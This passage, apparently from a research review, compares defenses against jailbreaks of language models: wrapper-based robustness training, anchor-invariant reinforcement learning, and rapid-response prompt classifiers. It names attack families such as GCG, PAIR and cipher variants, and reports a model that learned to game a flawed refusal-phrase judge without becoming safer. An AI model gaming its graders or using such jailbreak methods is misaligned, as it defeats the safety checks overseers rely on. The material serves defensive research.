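The average success rate of 15 attack families absent from the training data fell across three models from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT. Suffixes that GCG optimized separately against each model succeeded 47.1% of the time before training, 8.9% after WIFA-Boost and 21.8% after A-GCRT. But this test compares the methods only with the original models. Measuring how much of the improvement came from the shared wrappers would also require a comparison with a model trained on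 the same harmful requests in the ordinary way.

### Consistency when some answers are easier to grade

The variance term in A-GCRT treats every wrapper alike. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that this kind of penalty can backfire in reinforcement learning, because some answers are easier to grade than others. They present each request in several contexts, such as a multiple-choice question, where a simple rule can check the answer, and an open-ended jailbreak, where a language model has to judge it. Training can exploit the judge's mistakes.

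Let $R_a$ be the loss on the checkable version, called the anchor, and $R_o$ the loss on the open version. The variance of the two losses is $\tfrac14(R_a-R_o)^2$, and V-REx, an earlier method from domain generalization, penalizes it. Suppose $R_a = 0.1$ and $R_o = 0.5$. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $R_a$ is

$$\tfrac12(R_a - R_o) = -0.2,$$

so reducing the penalty involves raising $R_a$, which makes the model worse on the version with the reliable grades. The average loss, which training also minimizes, pulls the other way with a derivative of $\tfrac12$. If the two losses could move independently, the anchor would get worse only when the penalty's weight was above 2.5. In a real network they share weights, so no such clean threshold exists.

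Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) removes that pull on the anchor:

$$\big(R_o - \mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats $R_a$ as a constant, so the penalty can shrink only through changes in $R_o$. The penalty also raises $R_o$ if the open version scores better than the anchor, on the assumption that an unusually good score means the model has fooled the judge. This could penalize a model that really does handle the open version better.

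Wang and colleagues tested AIR with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on the same groups of prompts in each case. The safety results below come from new prompts made with different models and procedures. A group counts as correct only if the model handles every version of the request correctly.

| Training | Prompts correct | Groups correct |
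|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The training data are the same in every row, so the improvement must come from the objective. The result shows that a developer can train for consistent behavior across contexts directly on the weights that will be released. AIR has no inner step, so the result doesn't support meta-learning.

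The researchers made the test prompts differently from the training prompts, which isn't the same as holding out an attack family. The main results also don't include a test of over-refusal. An experiment with a deliberately bad judge, which rewarded any answer containing a stock refusal phrase, gives stronger evidence for anchors. The model trained with plain GRPO learned to satisfy the judge without becoming safer, while AIR still improved safety by using the reliable grades.

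### Adapting after deployment

When users find the first working jailbreaks after a model's release, developers face the kind of few-shot problem that Finn and colleagues designed MAML to solve. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a developer can defend against an attack after seeing only a few examples. The defense is a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot, and the chatbot's weights don't change.

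1. The defender observes one or more successful jailbreaks from each of six attack strategies.
2. Another language model writes 1,000 imitations per strategy, each aimed at a different harmful goal where possible.
3. The defender fine-tunes the classifier on the imitations and on ordinary user requests, and adjusts its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

With one example per strategy, this cut attack success more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on variants, such as one that replaced a Caesar cipher with Morse code. The variants test how far a defense extends within a known strategy, and are not new attack families.

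The imitations account for much of the benefit. The attacks' average success rate after fine-tuning was 12% without them and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. A classifier with MAML-trained starting weights might close part of that gap with fewer imitations, but Peng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning and didn't test this.

*AdaptiveGuard* automates the detection of new attacks. Its classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million weights, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and a large distance triggers an update. After updates on successive waves of attacks, its median F1 score on familiar prompts was still 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. An unusual but harmless prompt could also trigger an update, because the distance measures only how unfamiliar a prompt is.

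Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response can't make up for a first failure that does serious damage. Responding quickly works better when harm requires many successful requests, because the developer then has time to notice the attack. Like other filters, this approach doesn't protect open-weight models.

### The missing comparison

The table puts these methods next to the main two-level ones. A dash means that the method has no inner step during training.

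| Method | Inner data | Outer or only training data | Test on unseen attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG on images | Some image domains | Other image domains | No jailbreaks; hidden image domains | 66.8% accuracy; pooled training 67.0% |
| META-IR | Jailbreak prompts, for a search over reasoning | The same prompts | No family identified as held out | Attack success 48.2% → 8.9% on Llama |
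| ReFAT (min-max) | Harmful requests, with the refusal direction removed | The same requests, plus harmless ones | GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks | GCG success 13.3%; refusal training on the same data 28.3% |
| TAR | Harmful fine-tuning data | Separate refusal examples | Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Success before tampering 31.4%; refusal training 14.7% |
| AntiDote | Harmful prompts, for generated weight changes | Safe answers to harmful prompts, plus ordinary tasks | Several kinds of jailbreak prompt | Unsafe answers after tampering 7.4%; supervised fine-tuning 38.6% |
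| ReSA | – | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts from four sources | TAP, ReNeLLM and others | TAP success 14.4%; one source 25.6% |
| ASCoT | – | Combinations of known skills | Attacks published after the cutoff | Substantially more robust, with low over-refusal |
| WIFA-Boost | – | Harmful and harmless requests, in shared wrappers and plain | 15 families | Attack success 47.2% → 9.7% |
| AIR | – | Checkable and open versions of each request | New prompts, not held-out families | 60.8% of groups correct; GRPO on the same data 13.7% |
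| Rapid Response | – | Observed attacks and imitations | Variants of observed strategies | More than 15-fold drop in attack success |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods because the models, judges and attacks differ. Comparisons within a row are more useful. The ReFAT comparison shows that attacking a model's activations during training can help when the data stay the same, but it doesn't test whether dividing attack families between two levels helps.

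The missing experiment would train MLDG and a pooled baseline on the same jailbreaks and harmless requests, then test both on held-out families. WIFA's data would suit it well because every wrapper appears on both harmful and harmless requests. If one of the seven wrapper families were set aside for testing and another for validation, MLDG could train on ten pairs from the remaining five.

The experiment would also need two more pooled-training baselines, one with a single attack family in each batch, to control for data order, and one with a consistency penalty like the one in A-GCRT. All four versions should start from the same model and get equal computation and tuning. If MLDG beat plain pooled training but not the version with the consistency penalty, developers could get the same benefit without an inner step.
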